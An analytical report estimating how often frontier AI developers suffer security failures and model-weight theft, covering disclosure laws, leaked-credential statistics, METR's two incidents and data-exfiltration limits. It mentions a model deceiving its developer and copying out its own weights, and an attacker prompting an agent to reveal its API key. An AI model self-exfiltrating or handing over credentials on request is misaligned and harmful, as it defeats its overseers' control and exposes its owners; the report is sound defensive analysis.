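| Access by security researchers | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.33 | 9% |
| All, in 2026 only | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.27 to 1.94 | 57% |

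The uninvited outsiders are the hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 and the group that used Mythos. That row is a better starting point than the total for estimating the rate of hostile access.

The rate also depends on decisions about what to count:

- Adding one failure each for DeepSeek and xAI raises the overall rate to 0.41, or 34% a year. Counting the Mercor theft separately as well makes it 0.45, or 37%.
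- Adding four more developers with four years each and no known failures lowers it to 0.18, or 17%.
- Using only OpenAI and Anthropic gives 0.88, or 58%. This figure is too high for frontier developers in general because it selects the two companies for having had failures.

The failure rate does not look constant. There was one failure in the ten developer-years of 2023 and 2024, one in the six of 2025, and five in the six of 2026. If the rate had been constant, the chance of five or more of the seven falling in 2026 would have been about 2%. The failures aren't independent either. Three happened at Anthropic within about a month, two involved the same model, and two of the seven involved the same coding tool. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty.

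The 27% is close to the 30% from Wiz's study only by coincidence. Wiz counted leaked keys, most of which never made the news, and none of the seven failures is known to have begun with a key on GitHub. The 27% also falls within the 23% to 48% that the Cyentia Institute's model gives for companies with revenue above $10 billion. Cyentia's figure includes fraud, outages and leaks of customers' data, which the table excludes. A similar figure on a narrower definition suggests that frontier developers have more publicly known failures of this kind than other large companies do.

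### Publicity raises the count and secrecy lowers it

Frontier developers attract far more scrutiny than most companies. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* describes the interest in OpenAI's bug bounty, which offered up to $20,000 per flaw. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos amounted to a challenge to break in. Two of the seven failures were discovered only because researchers were looking for a way in.

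Small mistakes are also more likely to make the news when a company is closely watched. Nolan mentions that Apple shipped a new version of its App Store website in 2025 with debugging files that revealed the site's code, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code. At a less famous company, a forgotten setting on a store of draft web pages might go unnoticed. Some of the apparent difference between AI developers and other companies must therefore come from how closely people watch them. The same may be true of the difference between Anthropic, with five failures, and the four developers with none.

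AI tools may explain part of the rise in 2026. Hacktron and Cathedral both relied on them, and Nolan notes that coding agents make it easier to search public systems for files left open. These tools help researchers find existing flaws, which would raise the count even if security had not declined. But intruders can use the same tools, so the risk may have risen too.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. Journalists, researchers or unnamed sources broke the news before the developer did in all six cases where its origin is known. A failure that only the company noticed would probably be missing from the table, and OpenAI's reasons for silence in 2023 would apply to many thefts of technical information. Wiz's study found leaks at roughly 30 companies but named only two of them.

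The two biases affect different rows. Thousands of people now look for exposed files on the public internet, so the count of accidental publications is probably fairly complete for recent years. Intrusions are much easier to miss, so the rate of 0.09 for uninvited outsiders is more likely to be too low than too high. An estimate of the risk to model weights should use it as a lower bound.

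## Have model weights been stolen, and would the public know?

By December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. However, Meta and the French developer Mistral had each lost control of weights they had shared with outsiders, and in October 2026 criminals accessed unfinished models at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others.

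The absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that frontier developers are safe. If every theft becomes public, 20 developer-years without a known theft rule out a yearly chance of theft above about 14% per developer. If only 30% of thefts become public, that limit rises to about 39%. The share that becomes public is probably below 30% for thefts by foreign states.

### Weights that got out

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the files. Meta acknowledged that people had tried to get around its approval process and asked websites to take copies down, but the copies kept spreading. The leaker has never been publicly identified.

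In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best commercial model. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, and it contained a watermark, a hidden feature that identifies a copy.

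Meta and Mistral had both given these weights to people outside the company, and someone then leaked them in breach of the terms. Neither leak required a break-in. The two cases show what can happen when a developer shares weights, but they are poor evidence of how often intruders copy weights from a developer's own servers.

NovelAI, a smaller company that sells tools for writing stories and making images, did lose weights to an intruder. In October 2022, it announced that someone had broken into its code repositories, and its image models were soon circulating online. NovelAI had adapted them from an openly available model, so they were far less valuable than a frontier model.

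The closest case to weight theft in 2026 was at Fireworks AI, which has over 10,000 customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), an intruder used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customers' accounts. The company said the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

Fireworks didn't explain the last phrase. It could mean models still in training or files the intruder only partly copied. Fireworks doesn't develop frontier models, so the case doesn't count against the frontier developers' record, but it shows that ordinary criminals with a working credential can reach a company's models.

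### Using or imitating a model is different from taking it

News reports use "stolen" for at least two other things, both far more common than the theft of weights.

Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running a model at someone else's expense. The intruder logs in with a stolen key or finds a server that its owner left open. Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most came from people scanning for models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files. One attacker sent the decoy a full set of instructions for breaking into other companies' systems.

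Symantec's researchers refer to "the stolen model" in such an attack, but the attacker only uses the model through the victim's account and loses access once the victim cancels the key. The outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 had this kind of access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million.

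The other is imitation, or distillation, in which a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, later claimed "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls the practice "theft via distillation".

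The imitator ends up with different weights that reproduce some of the original's abilities. The quality of the copy depends partly on what the imitator can see. A model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before it answers, are especially useful for training, and developers often hide them. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers at the security company Xint move these traces between OpenAI's models, which could have made imitation cheaper.

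API queries can also expose some of a model's weights. In 2024, a team led by the researcher Nicholas Carlini used them to work out the exact weights of one layer in each of two small OpenAI models, for less than $20. But a thief would need every layer to run the model.

Counting hijacked accounts and imitation as stolen weights would distort the base rate. The rate for frontier developers would be high and based on plenty of data, but it would describe losses that a developer can limit by closing accounts.

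### What a record of no known thefts proves

If there are no events in 20 developer-years and the rate is constant, the earlier formula gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of −ln(0.05) ÷ 20 = 3.00 ÷ 20 = 0.15 events per developer-year. That is a 14% chance that a given developer has at least one event in a year.

This assumes that the public learns of every theft. If the true rate is λ and the public learns of only a share d of thefts, then known thefts happen at a rate of dλ, and the limit becomes

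λ = 3.00 ÷ (20 × d)

If d is 0.3, meaning a theft has a 30% chance of becoming public, 20 developer-years of observation count as only six. The limit is then 3.00 ÷ 6 = 0.50 thefts per developer-year, which corresponds to a 1 − exp(−0.50) = 39% chance that a developer has at least one theft in a year.

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit on the yearly probability |
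|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 26% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 39% |
| 10% | 1.50 | 78% |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. A record with no events also fits a true rate near zero, so it would be a serious mistake to conclude from the table that 39% of developers lose their weights each year.

The clean record is weaker evidence of a low theft rate if many thefts stay secret. Suppose the rate is either 0.01 or 0.10 thefts per developer-year, and someone initially thinks the two are equally likely. If every theft became public, the chance of a clean record would be 82% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one, so they should end up 86% confident in the lower rate. If only 30% of thefts became public, the chances would be 94% and 55%, and they should end up only 63% confident, a small change from the 50% they started with.

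Four further choices affect the limit:

- **Which developers count.** The six developers in the earlier count of public failures contribute 22 developer-years, which gives limits of 13% and 36%. But Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of most of their main models, and nobody needs to steal those. Without these two companies, 15 developer-years remain, and the limits rise to 18% and 49%.
- **Whether LLaMA counts.** Meta is one of the six, and the LLaMA leak happened in 2023. Leaving it out is reasonable for an estimate of theft from a developer's own systems. With one event in 20 developer-years, the limit would be 21% even if every such event became public.
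- **How long news takes.** OpenAI's 2023 intrusion became public 15 months after the company told its staff. If every theft took that long to surface, none since about October 2025 would be public yet. That removes 7.5 of the 22 developer-years and raises the 36% to 50%.
- **Whether the rate is constant.** The weights of 2026 are worth more to a thief than those of 2023. The six developers' record for 2026 alone covers six developer-years, and the limit from those is 39% with perfect publicity and 81% if 30% of thefts become public.

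### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Nobody has measured the 30%. It is the probability that a developer notices a theft, multiplied by the probability that the news then gets out. For example, it would be 30% if developers noticed three-quarters of thefts and revealed 40% of those. In the British government's survey, 40% of businesses told someone outside the business about their worst breach or attack, but often they told only a bank.

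Companies often find out about intruders within weeks, but many have to be told by someone else. In the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2024, the median time before the victim found out was 11 days. In 57% of cases the victim learned of the intrusion from an outside party, sometimes from the attackers themselves through a ransom demand. The median was five days when the attacker told the victim and 26 days when another outside party did.

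These medians leave out undiscovered intrusions, so they can't be used to estimate the share of thefts a developer would notice. Ransomware cases also lower the medians, while spies who want to stay hidden can go unnoticed for much longer. In 2025, Google described an espionage campaign, probably Chinese, against American technology companies and law firms, among others. The intruders had been inside victims' networks for 393 days on average. Victims often hadn't kept logs for that long, so investigators couldn't always establish how the intruders had got in.

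Even 11 days is plenty of time to copy weights if nothing limits the traffic. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. A transfer of that size should stand out, but only if the developer monitors every place where a copy exists.

The Fireworks case shows a different delay, between discovering an intrusion and understanding it. The company discovered the first breach on 6 October but did not report that the breach had affected incomplete models until five weeks later. A developer might confirm an intrusion but never be able to establish whether the intruder took the weights.

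### What the law would force a developer to reveal

A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen may have no duty to tell the public. The table covers cases where the theft hasn't yet injured anyone.

| Rules | Must the developer report the theft? | Who receives the report? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Usually no | State officials | Theft counts only after death or injury |
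| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, if it is a serious breach | The EU's AI Office, in confidence | Signing the code is voluntary |
| US securities rules | Yes, if it matters to investors | The public | Most private companies are exempt |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the three state laws requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents" define the term identically. The definition covers four kinds of incident. Three of them, including the theft of weights, count only if actual harm results. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This might cover a model that tricked its developer and copied out its own weights, but it would not cover theft by a human.

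New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act covered theft of weights whenever the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Later amendments replaced that wording with California's definition. The act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it can't have made any earlier theft public.

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report model theft even when no harm has followed. They also say existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary, which is too little for officials to judge how serious a theft was. Developers could object that detailed reports take time during an emergency and might themselves leak. Arnold and Llerena would address this by requiring a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the emergency is over, with firm confidentiality rules.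 These changes would help officials more than the public.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by their consequences, such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure, so a theft of model weights with no known consequences doesn't clearly qualify.

The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, fills much of this gap. It classes the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for a first report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office keeps the reports confidential, so a developer could comply fully with the code without the public hearing of a theft.

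American securities law is the only one of these regimes that requires public disclosure. Since December 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company makes that judgement itself. Lawyers for a company the size of Google could argue that the loss of one model wasn't material, particularly if a better one was due soon. The attorney general can also postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety, as it might well after a theft by a foreign state.

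Until recently the rule also didn't cover most of the relevant companies, because they were private. Google and Meta were already listed when it took effect. xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI and DeepSeek were still private. The rule therefore covers only about seven of the 22 developer-years, and almost none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

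### Why a developer or a thief would keep quiet

Announcing a theft doesn't get the weights back, and it could alarm customers and investors, draw in regulators and warn the thief that investigators are close. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, and news of a theft shortly before the listing could have been extremely expensive. OpenAI's executives kept the 2023 intrusion quiet when much less was at stake.

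The thief may have equally good reasons to keep the theft secret. A stolen model would be easiest to recognise if the thief sold access to it, but Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that this would be profitable. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI on price. Banerjee allows an exception for an unreleased model that offers unusually good value. Otherwise, a state would gain more by running the model privately for its own research or cyber operations, and outsiders would not see it being used.

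Imitation also makes theft harder to detect. If a rival produced a model that behaved much like OpenAI's, observers would suspect distillation first, and they would struggle to rule out theft without the rival's weights to compare.

### Why a theft might come out anyway

Large secrets at AI companies tend to reach journalists. According to The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters about years of internal security warnings. One was a 2023 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with board members after that year's intrusion. Responding to a theft of weights would involve security staff, executives, lawyers and probably the FBI, and any of them could talk.

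The public can also learn of thefts through prosecutions. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. According to the indictment, he began copying files in May 2022, but the public didn't learn of the case until the authorities arrested him 22 months later, in March 2024. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Neither case involved the theft of weights. Both became public because the authorities had a suspect they could arrest, which they rarely have when the thief works for a foreign intelligence service from abroad.

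Suppliers have to warn their customers about a breach, and those customers may then tell the public. Fireworks notified Notion, which makes workplace software, and Notion published its own notice. A breach at a cloud host or contractor holding a frontier developer's weights might become public the same way.

Companies that sell shares also disclose information they would otherwise keep private. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it had paused training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. The pause suggests that Anthropic considered its existing protection inadequate for the new model, but it isn't evidence of a theft.

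CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the same filing warned that foreign states, insiders and people hired under false identities might reach the company's models. American regulators have punished companies for describing a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. In 2024, the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle such a case. The filing is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic knew of no major theft when it wrote those warnings, though Anthropic could have missed one.

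### Is 30% a sensible figure?

How likely the public is to learn of a theft depends heavily on who the thief is. People who post weights online, as happened with LLaMA and miqu, reveal the leak themselves. Criminals who demand a ransom tell the victim and often threaten to publish what they stole. A state that steals a model to run on its own machines alerts neither the victim nor the public.

Overall, 30% of thefts would become public if, for example, states committed three-quarters of all thefts and 10% of those became public, while everyone else committed the remaining quarter and 90% of those became public (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30). These inputs are guesses, but they show how misleading a single figure can be. Under them, 20 developer-years without a known theft rule out a yearly chance above about 15% for theft by leakers and criminals, but only above 78% for theft by states.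 An estimate of the risk from states has to rest on what they can do and what they have stolen elsewhere, because the public record of thefts from frontier developers would look much the same whether states stole from them rarely or fairly often.

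## How often does a leaked credential lead to a serious loss?

A rough calculation from public data suggests that one to five in every thousand credential leaks lead to a publicly known incident. Theft of model weights must be much rarer, because the intruder also has to reach the weights and copy them out. Nobody has measured how often intruders do either. Finding a leaked credential is easier. When researchers planted working cloud keys on GitHub, strangers used them within minutes.

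### Five steps from a leak to stolen weights

A leaked credential leads to stolen weights only if five things happen. The chance that all of them do is

P = v × f × u × r × c

| Symbol | Probability that | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| v | the credential works | Several scans, mostly 9% to 42% |
| f | a hostile outsider finds it before the owner cancels it | Experiments with decoys, mostly cloud keys |
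| u | it opens something the intruder can use | Individual cases |
| r | the intruder gets from there to the weights | None |
| c | a full copy leaves before anyone stops it | None, though transfer times are easy to calculate |

With invented inputs of 20%, 90%, 10%, 1% and 50%, the result is 0.009%, or about one leak in 11,000. Raising r from 1% to 10% changes it to about one in 1,100, so the answer depends heavily on inputs that are guesses.

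The formula is exact only if each probability describes cases that have already passed the earlier steps. In practice, the probabilities come from studies of different organisations, and multiplying averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose three of the steps each succeed 10% of the time at careful companies and 90% of the time at careless ones, and half of all companies are careless. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But all three steps succeed 0.1% of the time (0.1³) at careful companies and 73% of the time (0.9³) at careless ones, so the true average is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

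Something like this is probably true of real companies. A company that leaves old keys active for years is also likely to have loose permissions and poor monitoring.

### How quickly do outsiders find a leaked key?

Researchers study leaked credentials by publishing decoys, which are real keys to accounts that hold nothing valuable, and recording when someone first uses them. Most use keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS). ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists at least nine such experiments from 2020 to 2023.

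The security company Clutch Security compared the most places. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) gives the results:

| Where Clutch published the key | Time until someone exploited it |
|---|---|
| GitHub, Docker Hub | Minutes |
| PyPI, Pastebin, Postman Community | Several hours |
| GitLab, Crates.io, public GitHub Gists, JSFiddle, Stack Overflow, Reddit, Quora | One to five days |
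| npm, private GitHub Gists | Nobody did |

Other experiments had similar results on GitHub, including Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) tested a different mistake, in which a company makes a private repository public. Codatus put a key in each of 75 repositories and made them public for between one minute and 12 hours. Nobody noticed them for about the first six minutes.

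Attackers can find credentials leaked on GitHub quickly because the site is easy to monitor. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that anyone can list all public repositories and follow new ones in real time. In 2018, Meli and colleagues could already find 99% of new files matching their search terms by searching every half hour with a single GitHub API key.

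The person who finds a leaked key isn't always a thief. A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors online attacks, posted keys on GitHub and turned off the alerts because there were so many. Nearly all the attempts to use the keys came from one company. Amazon also looks for leaked keys. *What Happened When One of My AWS Keys Was Leaked* (adamj.eu, 2019) describes a programming workshop where a participant accidentally published the teacher's keys. AWS phoned the teacher within minutes, but he was listening to a conference talk and didn't answer.

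According to Help Net Security, attackers often used Clutch's keys before AWS's alerts arrived. AWS also automatically quarantines exposed keys, but this only stops the holder from creating certain resources. The intruders could still log in, look around and try to gain higher privileges. AWS leaves it to the customer to cancel the key.

For a working AWS key that stays on GitHub for an hour, f is therefore close to 100%. It is probably much lower for most other credentials. AWS keys have a recognisable format, and thieves can quickly make money from them by running programs at the owner's expense. A password for a company's internal database is harder to recognise and to profit from quickly, and an outsider may not know which company it belongs to or be able to reach the database.

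A thief who wants one company's files can search more deliberately. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) describes decoy storage that researchers set up under the names of Fortune 500 companies and filled with fake financial data, because outsiders in an earlier round had targeted companies and downloaded planted files. A frontier developer's name would presumably attract at least as much interest.

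### What thieves do with AI keys

Most thieves who get a key to an AI service seem to want to use the service itself. In February 2026, someone with a stolen key ran up a bill of $82,314 in two days on Google's Gemini models, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The account belonged to three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month.

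In October 2026, criminals attacked companies that store many customers' keys. After a break-in at OpenCode, which runs a console where programmers keep their keys for several AI providers, users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode described the attack as large-scale distillation (Global Security Mag, *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges*, 2026). The cloud host Railway lost more, with about $740,000 in unauthorised AI usage (Under30CEO, *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill*).

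The Railway case also shows how an intruder can turn one credential into many. The attackers exploited an unknown flaw in Railway's build system to obtain an internal credential. They used it to copy the company's source code, then searched the code for more weaknesses and found a badly configured trust setting. That setting let them decrypt customers' stored secrets in as many as 100,000 workspaces. Railway believes they wanted to resell access to AI models or train rival ones.

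Even a leaked key from a frontier developer may only let someone run its models. In 2025, Marko Elez, who worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, published a script on GitHub that contained a private xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 xAI models and still worked after he had learned of the leak and the script was gone, according to TechRadar's *DOGE employee leaks private xAI API key from sensitive database* (2025). Nothing in the report suggests that the key gave access to the weights.

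These cases became public because someone lost money or a journalist took an interest, so they can't show what share of leaked keys cause a loss. But they suggest that u is high for AI keys if "useful" means the key is worth money, and much lower if it means the key offers a way to get model weights.

A thief who doesn't want the weights may still sell the access to someone who does. Verizon examined advertisements from access brokers, criminals who break into companies and sell the access to others. An ordinary account typically cost about $700, and an administrator's account about $1,300. Almost any serious attacker could afford to buy access at those prices instead of breaking in.

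### Does a leak predict a ransomware attack?

The most quoted evidence that leaks lead to serious losses is about ransomware. SpyCloud, which sells monitoring for leaked credentials, reports from Verizon's 2026 data that 73% of ransomware victims had a credential leak or an infostealer infection in the year before the attack. Half of those victims had one in the 95 days before the attack. An infostealer is malware that collects saved passwords and login tokens.

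SpyCloud reproduces Verizon's figures correctly. Verizon states the main one the other way round, as 27% of victims with no such event. But SpyCloud goes further than the data when it tells companies to treat an infostealer infection as a "ransomware precursor". Verizon's own discussion of the finding includes no comparison with companies that weren't attacked, and without one the 73% could mean almost anything:

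- If 40% of other companies also had a leak in a given year, companies with a leak would have about four times the ransomware risk of those without.
- If 73% of other companies had one, a leak would make no difference.
- If 85% did, companies with a leak would have about half the risk of the rest.

The figure for other companies is probably high, because small organisations in Verizon's dataset had a median of seven leak events in the year, and larger ones had about 20. An organisation whose leaks happen at random, at an average rate of seven a year, has a 99.9% chance of at least one in any year, whether or not anyone attacks it. The 73% is lower, so either leaks must be very unevenly spread or the medians must leave out organisations that had none.

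The 95-day gap is no stronger as evidence. If a company has two leaks at random times in a year, the median time since the latest one is 107 days, and with three leaks it is 75 days. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 95 days for companies with two or three leaks a year.

Verizon counts back from the day a victim's name became public, which is usually after the break-in, so some of the leaks may have happened after the intruders had broken in. Verizon also warns that ransomware gangs invent some of the victims they announce.

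An earlier SpyCloud analysis found that infostealer infections preceded only 22% of ransomware attacks on North American and European victims in 2023. The newer figure is much higher partly because it includes every kind of credential leak.

A better study would start with a group of companies and compare those that had leaks with those that didn't. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan did this for Searchlight Cyber's *The Correlation Between Dark Web Exposure and Cybersecurity Risk* (2024), with data on 9,410 organisations, which had an overall breach rate of 3.7% from 2020 to 2023. Organisations whose users' details appeared on criminal sites were 2.56 times as likely to suffer an attack, according to TechRadar's *Being mentioned on the Dark Web makes a company far more likely*.

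That is some evidence of a link, but the effect of the leaks themselves may be small. Risk & Insurance's *Company Information on Dark Web Correlates to Higher Cybersecurity Threat* reports that compromised users "alone" raised the risk by just 7%. This figure is probably lower because it excludes the effect of other warning signs that tend to appear at the same companies. Company size could also explain part of the 2.56, since large companies have more accounts to leak and more incidents of every kind. Searchlight Cyber, like SpyCloud, sells monitoring and benefits from a high number.

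### A rough rate per leak

Verizon's medians allow a crude estimate of how often a leak leads to a publicly known incident. A typical organisation in the Cyentia Institute's data has a 9.3% chance of such an incident in a year. If 13% to 20% of incidents begin with credential abuse, as Verizon's data on intrusions suggests, the chance of one caused this way is 1.2% to 1.9% a year. Dividing by seven leak events gives a chance of 0.17% to 0.27% per event.

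For companies with revenue above $10 billion, the yearly chance of an incident is 23% to 48%. The same calculation with 20 leak events gives 0.15% to 0.48%.

These figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The medians may describe mainly ransomware victims, and the larger organisations in Verizon's data are mostly smaller than the $10 billion companies. Some intruders guess passwords instead of using leaked ones, which biases the estimate upwards, while incidents that stay secret bias it downwards. The estimate also covers all publicly known incidents, most of them far less serious than the loss of a frontier model.

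### METR's two near-misses

METR, which tests what AI models can do, has published an unusually detailed account of two attacks on its systems (METR 2026). METR doesn't list weights among the data it holds, but it has access to unreleased models and to confidential information about how developers train them. Most of its researchers can't access this material.

The first attack began in March 2026. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, through a web app that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had used an AI tool to write most of the app ("vibe coding"), and a flaw in the code silently disabled the login check. For several days, anyone on the internet could use the app.

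METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names related to AI agents. The attacker didn't need great skill to break in. They prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key, then added a login key to the server so they could return. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of access to publicly available models. METR didn't have to pay because the developer had given it the usage for free.

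A bill of nearly $30,000 a day sounds hard to miss, but METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its staff often run very large tests, especially on unreleased models, and were used to odd error messages about usage limits.
- The internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that providers had refused for exceeding those limits.
- Because the usage was free, there was no natural ceiling on spending, and METR had no way to set one for that key.

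Once METR realised that the extra usage wasn't part of a test, it traced the key to the server, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and searched independently for further damage.

The second attack came in early May, when someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried stolen passwords, and sent phishing messages to staff.

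At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database through a public website that displays records of its tests. The tool normally returned only published data, but a bug let outsiders reach unpublished results. The database should have held results only from publicly available models, but because of a separate mistake it also contained some output from sensitive models.

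The hackers had tried the tool in passing before METR knew about the campaign. METR took the tool down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher eventually found and reported the bug. METR's records contain no sign that the hackers found it or saw any private data.

| Step | Stolen key, March | Database bug, May |
|---|---|---|
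| Did the way in work? | Yes | Yes |
| Did attackers find it? | Yes | They tried the tool but apparently missed the bug |
| Could it open something useful? | Yes, public models | Yes, some sensitive output |
| Did they reach sensitive material? | No, the researcher had no access to any | No |
| Who noticed? | METR, after about three weeks | An outside researcher |

In March, a deliberate control limited the loss. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the stolen key didn't give the hackers any. In May, METR was mostly lucky. The control meant to keep sensitive output out of the database had already failed, and the hackers didn't reach that output only because they happened not to find a bug.

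This is METR's own account, and METR depends on the trust of the AI companies whose models it tests. Several of those companies read the text before publication, and METR made minor changes to the wording. But the account includes details that an organisation concerned only with its image would have left out, such as the fact that METR restored the faulty tool.

### Controls that break the chain

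A leaked credential is less likely to work when someone finds it if it expires quickly. Judging by Clutch's results, a one-hour lifetime would have stopped the people who found keys on GitLab or Reddit, but not those watching GitHub. Short lifetimes also keep old leaked keys that still work from accumulating. They help less if an intruder controls the machine that requests new keys, as the attacker who broke into the researcher's server could have returned for each replacement.

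Separating access lowers r. If the credentials for customer accounts, source code and weights share no permissions, an intruder who steals one has to break in again to reach another. METR now runs its public websites in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a misconfigured website can't expose internal data. Separation works only if sensitive files stay in the systems meant for them, and METR's database shows how easily they can end up elsewhere.

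A developer can also require two people to approve any request to copy the weights. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over each approver's account in a given year. If the two takeovers are independent, the chance of both is 0.04%. But the same phishing campaign might catch both people, or the intruder might use the first account to deceive the second person. If taking over one account raises the chance of taking over the other to 25%, the chance of both is 0.5%. The rule gives no protection if one administrator can switch it off, or if the intruder is already on a server that has the weights in memory.

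### Limits on outgoing data

The last barrier is how fast data can leave. A two-terabyte file is 2 million megabytes, so copying it at one megabyte a second takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

Slower copying gives the developer more time to notice. The last column of the table is based on an invented 10% chance of detection for each day of copying, so the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.9 to the power of the number of days.

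| Speed limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB a second (a one-gigabit connection) | 4.4 hours | 98% |
| 10 MB a second | 2.3 days | 78% |
| 1 MB a second | 23 days | 9% |

Such a low limit is practical because language models mostly output text, which takes up little space. At about four characters per token, one megabyte a second is 250,000 tokens a second, probably far more than a single server running a frontier model produces. The limit would be much more inconvenient for researchers who move large files between machines, so a developer would have to keep that work inside the protected network.

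A thief can shorten the 23 days. Storing each weight with four bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size, though it lowers the model's quality somewhat. The copy then takes less than six days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 9% to 54%. If the limit applies to each server rather than to the whole network, an intruder who controls 23 servers can send a different part of the file from each and finish in a day. Backup connections need the same limit, and no network limit stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

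The 10% daily chance of detection may also be too high. The thief who stole METR's key went unnoticed for three weeks, long enough to copy about 1.8 of the two terabytes at one megabyte a second. METR's staff had become used to unusual activity, and large AI developers move far more data than METR does. A developer can rely less on its staff's attention by automatically cutting a server's connection once the server has sent more than a set amount, such as 50 gigabytes, and keeping it closed until someone has checked why.

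## How far do capable attackers raise the rate for frontier developers?

Frontier developers probably suffer serious intrusions at least two to three times as often as other large companies. That estimate comes from comparing a few small counts, and nobody has measured the difference directly. When a developer's staff publish a key or leave a server open, capable attackers make it more likely that someone finds the mistake, knows how to use it and keeps going until they reach something valuable. They don't change how often staff make these mistakes.

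### Why the average company is a poor guide

Most intruders in breach statistics are opportunistic. They scan the internet for a known flaw or a working password, break into whatever systems they find, and look for a way to make money. A company can often avoid them by being slightly harder to break into than other companies, because the attacker loses little by switching targets.

A thief who wants a particular frontier model can't take another company's files instead, so they have reason to try again after failing. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. The true chance would be lower because real attempts aren't independent, and one good defence may stop all of them. But some attackers do persist. In January 2024, Microsoft discovered that Russian intelligence hackers had been reading its executives'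 email. It later reported that some of the group's activity, such as password guessing, grew as much as tenfold the following month.

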